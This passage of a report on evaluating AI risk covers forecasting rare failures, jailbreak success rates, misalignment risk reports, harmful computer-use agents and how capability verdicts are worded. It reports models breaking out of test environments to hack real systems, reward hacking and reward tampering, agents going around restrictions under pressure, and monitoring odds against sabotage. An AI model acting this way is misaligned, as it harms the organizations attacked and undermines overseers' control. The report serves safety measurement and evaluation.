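A flaw with a very specific trigger is hardest to forecast. If the concentrated model's single bad prompt were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, and every other prompt had a p(x) of exactly zero, a thousand test prompts would almost certainly all score zero. Jones and colleagues' method would then have no trend to extend, and importance sampling over replies would correctly give zero for each prompt. The forecasts work when risk increases gradually from safer prompts to more dangerous ones, which doesn't happen with a trigger like this.

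ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, began studying rare outputs partly because it worries that a model could behave well in training but badly when it recognizes that it is in real use. Evaluators can't sample real use in advance, so ARC proposes defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible situation some small probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic action across that distribution.

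Searching for a bad input might never succeed, even if one exists. ARC's example is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any text into a code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a particular code, but if we treat the codes as random, we can easily calculate the chance that a random text will produce it. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a model's rare behavior in a similar way, using statistics of its internal activity instead of examples of failure.

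The evidence for this is thin so far. ARC tried importance sampling and estimates from internal activity on models with one to four layers, where the rare event was a single unlikely word, and importance sampling did better. Parulekar and Liu later improved on ARC's internal method by some measures, again only in very small models. Nobody has shown that the internal method can find a hidden trigger in a model that people use.

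Developers can at least watch for new inputs after release. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring p(x) on live prompts and tracking the maximum. If the maximum rises faster than forecast, the developer may have time to act before the model gives a harmful reply. For the most dangerous behaviors, though, this requires sampling many replies to each real user's prompt, and monitoring gives no warning of a trigger that works the first time someone sends it.

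## Cases where neither question is enough alone

A developer may know what its model can do at its best and how often it misbehaves with ordinary users, and still not know how dangerous it is. Neither figure gives the chance that a determined attacker will get past a capable model's safeguards. Developers need to measure that chance separately, along with three other risks: an agent that almost never misbehaves may still do something disastrous, a harmless instruction may lead to serious damage, and millions of slight nudges may change an election.

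### Safeguards on a capable model

Once a developer accepts that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the useful quantity is

B(a, k) = the chance that attacker a gets the help they need within k attempts

where a stands for a stated level of skill, money and time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, estimates the simplest version of this, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The attacks come from the company's public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes. The table gives the tracker's results for three models from November 2026.

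| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Few attackers would stop after one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the biological figures would grow as follows.

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% |
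| 50 | 77% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.8% |

On a single attempt, Gemini 4 Neon is about twice as easy to break. After a hundred attempts, the difference hardly matters.

Real attempts are not independent, and attackers differ greatly. In Gray Swan's challenge of November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. The company counts each message as an attempt, and 2.8% of attempts broke a model. Participants averaged about 1,260 messages each, enough for nearly everyone to succeed at least once if each message had an independent 2.8% chance. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up early, while someone who finds a working method can reuse it on other questions or models. The 2.8% average is therefore higher than most participants' chance of success per message and lower than that of the best participants.

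For this reason, evaluators should report B separately for different attackers, such as a novice with an afternoon and a specialist with a month. They also have to define success, because one break may produce an answer to only one question, while a weapons project would raise dozens. A jailbreak that works on nearly every question is far more dangerous than one that works once, even if both count as a single break.

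The developer can limit the number of attempts by banning people who keep trying. At a break rate of 2.9%, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds 77% of the time. Halving the break rate would lower that to 52%, but banning the attacker after five attempts would lower it to 14%. Attackers can open new accounts, so the real benefit would be smaller, but the one-attempt break rate would not reflect any of it.

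Measuring B for skilled attackers takes a lot of skilled work, and developers have to repeat it whenever they change a safeguard. Anthropic therefore set out to automate it. Its roadmap goal was a system that would outperform "the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants" in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 19, 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. It had compared the system with the bounties it ran from April to September, using the same eight questions and the same three generations of biological weapons classifiers.

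Automation makes it practical to test every new classifier with thousands of attempts and plot how B rises with effort. However, the comparison used only eight questions, and Anthropic was assessing its own system. Anthropic explains in the roadmap that it also wants the system to keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams, but a system that outperforms bounty hunters may still do worse than a government's specialists.

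An accurate break rate is also useless for assessing a route that the safeguard doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Attackers look for the weakest route they can reach, so evaluators should estimate B for each route and report the highest figure rather than an average, which would hide a small unprotected route.

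### An agent that rarely misbehaves

When nobody is attacking the model, an evaluator would normally measure how often it misbehaves. But a capable agent could do irreparable damage in one run, so even a tiny rate of misbehavior may be too high. A capability test isn't enough alone either, because many models could do serious damage but most of them may never attempt it.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to its test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of three incidents, involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to Anthropic, these models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers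 and monitoring that normally prevent misuse.

Six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, or one in 23,500. Those six runs involved intrusions into three organizations' computers, whereas a developer might be pleased if a chatbot gave bad medication advice that rarely. The estimate is imprecise because four of the six runs affected the same organization. Treating the three incidents as independent gives a 95% interval from about one incident in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000. The rate is an even poorer guide to other uses, because such an incident can happen only if the model can reach the internet.

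In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic identifies two alignment failures. Its models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to solve the test. Anthropic adds that the tests contributed. The model was told it had no internet access when it did, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

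For this kind of risk, evaluators need to estimate how often a model has a chance to do severe harm, how often it takes that chance, whether it can succeed, and whether anyone would stop it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the most detailed attempt so far to combine such estimates. It covers the company's strongest models as of July 15, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors, or copying itself to outside computers.

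*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, sets out the report's reasoning. For misalignment that arises without anyone intending it, Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds, and calculates each as

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The factors have ratings instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
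|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, and present across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, and limited to particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Propensity mostly determines the first factor, while capability affects the other two. Anthropic rates the harm from known misalignment as low because the bad behavior it has seen came from models trying too hard to complete a task. For misalignment limited to particular situations, part of the argument is that current models are not capable enough to carry out every step of a catastrophe.

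The report's central claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is about capability. Anthropic argues that the models are bad at planning without writing their reasoning down and at disguising what they do. If so, a model with dangerous tendencies would probably have left evidence of them, so finding none is reassuring. If the models are good at hiding, finding none means very little, and several of the other ratings no longer hold either.

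If a model has to attempt sabotage ten times before it does real damage, and monitors have an independent 25% chance of catching each attempt, they will catch at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). If the model were better at hiding and the chance of catching each attempt were only 2.5%, they would catch at least one 22% of the time. Repeated attempts help someone who is trying to jailbreak a model, but here they help the people watching for sabotage, provided those people can still undo the damage when they find out. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would stop irreversible acts.

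Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment by one step, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the company's individual claims still pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them, not because it had measured a rise in misbehavior. For example, the Hugging Face attack made it less confident that large-scale misalignment would arise only if someone deliberately trained a model that way. The report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, as Mowshowitz notes, so the overall risk cannot be very low.

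Mowshowitz accepts the overall rating but doubts many of the arguments for it. His best objection is that Anthropic relies on noticing misbehavior, yet it did not notice that its models had broken into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, about three months before the company found it. In Anthropic's defense, these runs took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It monitored its internal coding agents more systematically. This defense weakens the objection, but it also shows that the chance of detection varies by setting, so a single rating for it is too coarse.

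He also objects that the report focuses on deliberate harm, while much of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of the models pursuing other goals. This is a serious gap, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network to finish an assignment can do as much damage as one that breaks in to harm the hospital.

Outside review has been mixed. In March, before these incidents, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts. METR's November review of the August report concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That criticism doesn't directly concern misalignment, but it matters for any argument that models are not yet capable of something, because the argument will stop being true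 sooner if research is moving faster than the report assumes.

Evaluators can learn something about rare, severe misbehavior from milder kinds that occur often enough to measure. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, in 25 ordinary scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. To find out whether such cheating could lead to something worse, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's public models did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. A high rate of cheating is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, although nobody knows how to convert that rate into a rate of catastrophes.

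### Serious damage from harmless requests

Computer-use agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. They can do severe damage during an ordinary task, even when the user means no harm. In one example, a user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent changed a security setting for the whole machine.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for such cases. It started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work. For each task, a language model described damage that an agent might plausibly do and slightly reworded the instruction to make that damage more likely. Other models checked that the new instruction was still realistic and harmless. The agent then carried it out, and a model judged the result. If the agent had done no harm, the system revised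 the instruction and tried again, up to ten times.

The team began with 361 combinations of a task, a kind of damage and a reworded instruction. On tasks involving the operating system, the search found harmful behavior by Claude 4.5 Haiku for 72.5% of the combinations and by OpenAI's Operator for 81.6%. On tasks that used several applications, the figures were 60.8% and 67.8%. For Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model, the search succeeded on more than 80% of a sample of 120. In about a tenth of the combinations, Haiku caused harm that the judge rated high or critical. Researchers who checked a set of the harmful cases agreed that about 80% of them were harmful.

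These percentages show how often a search succeeded when it used each failure to revise the instruction and stopped at the first success, not the chance that an agent damages a user's computer. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one revision after the first reworded instruction. The search is similar to elicitation, but it looks for a model's worst behavior on harmless requests instead of its best performance.

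The study includes a baseline, but it is too small to estimate a harm rate. The team ran each original task five times with Haiku and Operator and, for those agents, kept only the tasks that had caused no harm. Five harmless runs of a task are still consistent with a harm rate as high as 45% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The baseline therefore shows that the changed wording usually mattered, but it doesn't show that the original tasks were safe.

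A further experiment comes closer to what users would experience. Jones, Zhang and colleagues gave 117 instructions that researchers had confirmed as successes to seven other agents, running each instruction three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figure was 41%, so between 14% and 41% of its individual runs were harmful, depending on whether each of those instructions caused harm in one run or all three. A user who happened to write one of these instructions would therefore face a considerable risk.

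The search can't show how many people write such instructions, because it selects them for the trouble they cause, regardless of how common they are. Developers could still use it to decide where to measure a rate. The team grouped its successes by what they had in common, and one recurring pattern was a vague request to clean up files, which led agents to delete too much. A developer could find out how often real users make requests like that, test the agent on a random sample of them, and weight the result by their share of traffic. The rate should also include ordinary blunders, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they lose the user's files too. The study excludes these because it is about agents that misjudge what the user wants.

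A developer can fix a problem before measuring how often it occurs. If an agent can wipe a folder because someone asked it to tidy up, making it ask first is easy and worthwhile even if the request is rare. The rate matters when the fix has serious drawbacks, for example if the agent would have to ask permission so often that people stopped reading the question.

### Small harms that add up

The persuasive effect of one slanted reply may be too small to notice, but a chatbot can reach a large part of a country's voters. Institutions disagree about how to classify this risk. Gray Swan lists harmful manipulation among catastrophic risks, next to chemical and biological weapons. Google has a capability threshold for it, but OpenAI removed political persuasion from the risks it tracks with capability thresholds.

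A capability test can show how persuasive a model is when someone tries to make it persuasive. That matters for a deliberate campaign, but cost and reach matter just as much. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) considers speed, scale and depth when assessing how much AI adds to the harm in the misuse cases it describes. These dimensions make sense for manipulation too, since a model no more persuasive than a human propagandist could still write to a million people individually. However, the cases a company caught can't show how many others it missed.

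For manipulation that nobody intended, a behavior rate is a better start, but it leaves out the direction of the effect. Imagine that 20 million voters ask a chatbot about an election, 5% get a slanted reply, and one in 200 of those changes their vote as a result. That makes

20,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 5,000 changed votes

If each slanted reply favors a side at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical net gain for either side is about 70 votes. If every slanted reply favors the same side, that side gains all 5,000 votes. The behavior rate is 5% in both cases, so evaluators should report the average lean as well as the share of slanted replies. One way to measure the lean is to ask matched questions about opposing candidates.

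Evaluators also need to know how much a reply changes what people think, which graders can't determine from the text. A randomized experiment can measure this by comparing people who saw a slanted reply with people who saw a neutral one. But if the true effect is half a percentage point and opinion is evenly divided, the experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of 2,000 people may therefore miss an effect that could decide a close election.

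Slight persuasion differs from the medication chatbot's serious errors, each of which can send an identifiable person to hospital. No single conversation is a serious incident, so investigating complaints one by one would probably miss the problem, and the developer has to measure the total effect across conversations. A single update can also change the lean of every conversation on the same day, and the harms are then no longer separate events that cancel out.

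### Curves instead of averages and best scores

All four cases depend on circumstances that one number leaves out, such as the attacker's persistence, the pressure on an agent or the wording of an instruction. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring how behavior changes with these circumstances. They write the quantity as

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behavior v, given the features π of the situation and the features θ of the system. An evaluator keeps the system fixed, changes one feature of the situation at a time, and records how the probability moves. That feature might be a demand of the task, such as the number of steps in an attack, or an incentive, such as a sign that nobody is watching.

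In a hypothetical case, two companies use the same agent for different work. The agent sometimes meets a restriction it is supposed to respect, and the chance that it goes around the restriction depends on how much pressure it is under to finish.

| Pressure to finish | Chance of going around the restriction | Company A's tasks | Company B's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 95% | 60% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 4.9% | 30% |
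| Severe | 2% | 0.1% | 10% |

The behavior rate is about 0.016% at company A and 0.24% at company B, which is 14 times as high for the same agent. A test with equal numbers of tasks at each level would give a rate of 0.7%, which is wrong for both. With the probability at each level, either company can calculate the rate for its own mix of work. It can also see that the agent is most dangerous under severe pressure, and keep the agent away from urgent jobs.

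The proposal would also help with behavior that nobody can safely test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying harmless tasks that share a structure with the dangerous one, then extending the resulting curve to the dangerous task. Engineers similarly estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails. AISI's time horizons already resemble such a curve, since they relate a model's success at hacking to how long each task would take a skilled person.

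The main drawback is the number of tests required. Five levels of difficulty, four of pressure and three of monitoring make 60 combinations. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% in each one takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or 180,000 in total. Ruling out a rate of one in 23,500, the rate of the incidents in Anthropic's evaluations, would take more than four million runs in total. Evaluators can reduce these numbers by assuming that the probability changes smoothly between levels, but they could then miss the narrow failures they are looking for.

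Choosing the features is even harder. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory identifies which features of a situation matter to an AI system, and they compare the field to thermometry before anyone knew which physical quantities reliably tracked heat. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried, for example, could greatly raise a model's chance of complying without making the request harder or adding an obvious incentive. A curve that plotted only difficulty and incentive would miss the effect of those rewordings.

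An attacker needs only one wording that works, so a developer protecting a model that could help make a weapon has to search for that wording. A smooth curve based on typical prompts could make the model look safer than it is.

The approach is most practical when evaluators have already seen a failure and want to know what caused it. Anthropic is studying its incidents this way, rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment. It also now asks evaluators to tell a model that it *should not* use the internet, instead of claiming that it *has no* access. Evaluators could test that advice by restarting the runs shortly before the break-in and changing only the sentence about internet access. From that point, the behavior may be common enough to compare its rate under the two wordings in hundreds of runs, whereas finding it once in randomly sampled evaluations would take tens of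 thousands of runs.

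## What each result allows an evaluator to say

Evaluators report their results to people who will act on them, and a single word can overstate the evidence. For example, an evaluator might write that a model "cannot" do something when they know only that it did not do it in testing.

### What success and failure show

A model that completes a dangerous task once can do that task under those conditions, but if it fails, evaluators know only that their effort didn't bring out the ability. A greater effort might have.

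Suppose evaluators think a model is as likely as not to have some ability. Let e be the chance that their test brings out the ability if the model has it, and suppose the test wrongly records a success 1% of the time if the model doesn't. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(1 − e) / [(1 − e) + 0.99]

and after a success it is e / (e + 0.01).

| Chance that the test brings out a real ability (e) | Chance the model has it after a failure | Chance the model has it after a success |
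|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 48% | 91% |

A success is convincing even from a weak test, but a failure is convincing only if e is high. Evaluators can't measure e directly for a new model, so they can only argue that it is high by pointing to the effort they made.

Successes need checking too, because they don't always come from the model's own ability. Guessing on 40 multiple-choice questions with four options will get about ten right. A model may also have seen the answers in training, or a skilled tester may have supplied the crucial idea. When Anthropic had some of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with Claude Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they needed their own expertise to get useful information out of the model. A success in such a session is evidence of what the person and the model can do together.

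An evaluator reporting a negative result should describe the search. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of" a jailbreak of critical severity, which is a claim about what its testers found. Anthropic also temporarily kept a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which is sensible because one that severe could still exist.

### From a proxy task to a real threshold

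Success on a proxy task shows only that the model can do that task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

An evaluator can rule a capability out with an easy test that any model with the dangerous ability would pass, but ruling it in takes a test at least as demanding as the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score is only minor evidence that a model can, because choosing the right option is much easier than helping with a real experiment.

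Evaluators can conclude from a high score that a model could help a novice make a weapon only if they make several further assumptions. The questions must test an ability that the novice lacks. The novice must be able to get answers from the model as good as those in the evaluation, and to recognize bad ones. Other obstacles, such as handling cells or obtaining materials, must not stop the project. And the grader must pass only answers that would work in practice.

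Anthropic used three kinds of automated test to check Mythos 5.1 against CB-1, the company's threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. The last test involves designing DNA that gets past the checks of companies that sell DNA. The model met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but even the lower of Anthropic's two concern levels requires all ten.

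Anthropic doubts that the DNA test predicts real success. The test's grading can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so neither a high nor a low score is strong evidence. Anthropic plans to drop the test. Based on all its evidence, it concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

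### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can directly test the assumption that novices can turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training in safety and in using AI, but none in biology.

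The five tasks modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

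The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (a ratio of 1.25, p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The team added this analysis afterwards because few people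 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

A fair summary of the trial is that novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet, that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and that AI probably gave modest help with individual steps. The headline "AI does not help novices" would be wrong because it treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that none exists. "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would also mislead, since it leaves out that the interval around the estimate includes the possibility of no benefit.

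A null result is most useful when it also sets an upper limit on the effect. Hong and colleagues argue that, given their pooled estimate, an average benefit of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help the threshold allows, which a developer should decide before seeing the interval.

The limit applies only to the models in the trial. These initially included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was added on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The trial therefore can't show how much Mythos 5.1 would help a novice. The trial also didn't include experts, who may ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

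The trial also did not test the worst case for novices. Participants used ordinary chat products, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. The trial measured the average benefit across 77 people, but a threat may come from the few who use a model best. In other respects, the work was easier than a real project, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants work on each task separately.

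### How developers word their verdicts

Developers can rarely answer with a plain yes or no, so they use several intermediate verdicts, some of which are stronger claims about the model than others.

"Below the threshold" is the strongest verdict, because it requires an upper bound on what the model can do. Anthropic gives this verdict for CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied largely on the judgments of people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for its help, and none rated it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, started with overly optimistic plans, and made mistakes that only experts were likely to catch.

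One result is harder to reconcile with that verdict. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three did not. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The model may largely replace specialists, which is close to what CB-2 describes, or five teams may be too few to reveal a difference. Anthropic interprets the result to mean that generalists overcame most of the gap but specialists kept a modest advantage.

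Three weeks later, Anthropic also judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. Such a comparison saves work, but it is only as sound as the earlier verdict. Anthropic had called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5, the model before Mythos 5.1, "a much less clear judgment" than those before it.

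Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from its system card. Teams again had 16 hours, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. He is right to ask, because Anthropic could state in advance which combination of results would cross the threshold, even if a threshold based on replacing rare experts can't be reduced to a single score.

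"Treated as above the threshold" describes a decision about safeguards. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the protections anyway. This is a good policy because the protections don't have to wait for a slow study. But Anthropic's wording doesn't always make clear that this is a precaution. In the results for Mythos 5.1, it concludes that the model "may cross" CB-1, and elsewhere it says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. Many people read only the summary at the front, where Anthropic presents the precaution as a finding: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

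"Cannot rule out" describes the evaluators' evidence. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it cited several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and published no scores. A developer with a very weak test could truthfully say the same of any model. The phrase was informative about Astra because OpenAI had been able to place earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. This finding justified stricter security right away, but it did not yet justify claiming that Astra had Critical capabilities.

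A developer can also call a result inconclusive. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic set the result aside because models now score near the test's maximum and the people they tried to manipulate were simulated. A high score proves little if simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones. But the test can no longer rule the capability out, so "inconclusive" here means much the same as "cannot rule out" and calls for the same caution.

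Anthropic has used a forecast to judge whether it has met its AI research threshold, an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. In September, it wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling and that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers. On November 10, 2026, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, which covers expected as well as observed acceleration. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

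These statements are compatible because one is about an existing model and the other is about future models. A forecast lets a developer prepare before the danger arrives, but readers can judge it only if they know the trend behind it and the date by which it should come true. The evidence about the present was also close to the threshold. Mowshowitz, who objects that Anthropic did not apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is just under 2 and its range extends well above 2, it supports "cannot rule out" better than "below".

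Anthropic writes that external testing of Opus 5.5 was "consistent with" its judgment on AI research. An evaluator cannot conclude from this that METR confirmed the model was below a threshold, because METR (2026) specifies that it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR's evaluation was also preliminary and limited to five tasks and ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text.

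### What to report

Outsiders can check a verdict only if they know how the evaluators reached it. A report on a capability should contain at least the eight items below, filled in for the invented model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A small trained team with a stolen copy of the weights, one month and $100,000 |
| Model version | The final version before release |
| Refusals | Removed, with all filters off |
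| Tools | Command line, web search and a scaffold, after fine-tuning on similar tasks |
| Budget | Twenty times the usual token limit |
| Attempts | Ten per task: 14 of 40 tasks completed at least once, 9 on a typical single attempt |
| Human baseline | Specialists without AI completed 25 of the 40 |
| Margin | Six tasks below the threshold of 20, or 64 times the budget if the trend continues |

A behavior rate needs different information.

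| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Users of the consumer app who share their data, excluding temporary chats |
| Denominator | 100,000 randomly sampled conversations |
| Dates | March 1 to 14 |
| Safeguards | The system prompt and filters that users had |
| Grader accuracy | Catches 90% of harmful replies; people checked every flag |
| Interval | 0.02% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.012% to 0.032% |
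| Severity | About one harmful conversation in 1,000 leads to a hospital stay |

A model's name doesn't fully identify what evaluators tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a refusal rate for one doesn't apply to the other. The label "refusals removed" can also be inexact. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. McCaslin and colleagues note that versions with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model. A careful report therefore gives scores both with and without safeguards.

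An undated result can mislead readers because a model's behavior can change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' results were steady, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

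STREAM's 28 criteria cover most of the capability list. They also include several items the list lacks, such as a sample question, the origin of the answer key, how well graders agreed, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out. McCaslin and colleagues also ask what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong, how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The questions about time and disagreement would be especially useful when a company is testing its own model before a scheduled launch. STREAM's checklist has no separate item for the margin below a threshold, although it does cover predictions of near-term performance.

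A developer may object that so much detail is a burden and could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Developers can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. A more serious limitation is that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could receive full marks for a perfect description of a poor test.

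STREAM doesn't deal with typical traffic, so it helps less with behavior rates. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, fills some of the gap. It asks them to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, to cite evidence that the behavior matters, to admit where that evidence is thin, and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful replies. The rate list should therefore begin with a definition of the behavior and end with the over-refusal rate.

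### Common misstatements

| Misstatement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 99% of weapons questions, so the risk is low. | The model refused 99% of these questions when asked once. Its capability without refusals and its resistance to persistent attackers need separate tests. |
| The behavior appeared in 0 of 500 conversations, so it never happens. | None of 500 randomly sampled conversations contained the behavior, so its rate is probably below 0.6%. |
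| A tester got the model to do this, so users will meet it. | The model did this in response to prompts written to make it fail. A sample of ordinary use would show how often users meet it. |
| The model beats experts on virology questions, so it can help a novice make a virus. | The model beats experts on these questions. Whether novices can use its answers in a laboratory is a separate matter. |
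| The new model scored higher, so it is more dangerous. | The new model scored higher on the same version of the test, by more than the margin of error. |
| The model misbehaved in under 0.01% of replies, so the problem is negligible. | Monitors that catch a stated share of cases flagged under 0.01% of a stated number of replies, with a stated range of severity. |

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a model with a 99% refusal rate still has a 63% chance of getting an answer. An evaluator who sees no failures in 500 conversations can use the rule of three to set an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, but that would still allow as many as 300,000 failures a day on a service with 50 million daily conversations.

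A tester's success means different things for different risks. For a weapons capability, one real success may be all the evidence a developer needs. For bad medication advice, one success gives the developer a problem to fix but doesn't show how many patients it affects.

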